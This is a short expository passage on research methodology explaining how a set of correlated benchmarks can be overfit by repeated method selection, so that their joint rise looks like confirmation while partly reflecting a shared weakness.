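A set of benchmarks is also expensive to run, which favours large groups, and it can become a target just as a single score can. In the example with five successive contests, half of the lasting gain on one benchmark was real. With four benchmarks that share half of their metric-specific variance, about 62 percent would be real, and four-fifths of the rest would come from the weakness the benchmarks have in common. All four scores would rise together, so their agreement would look like confirmation. Researchers would need a differently built measure that was not used to choose the methods to expose the weakness.
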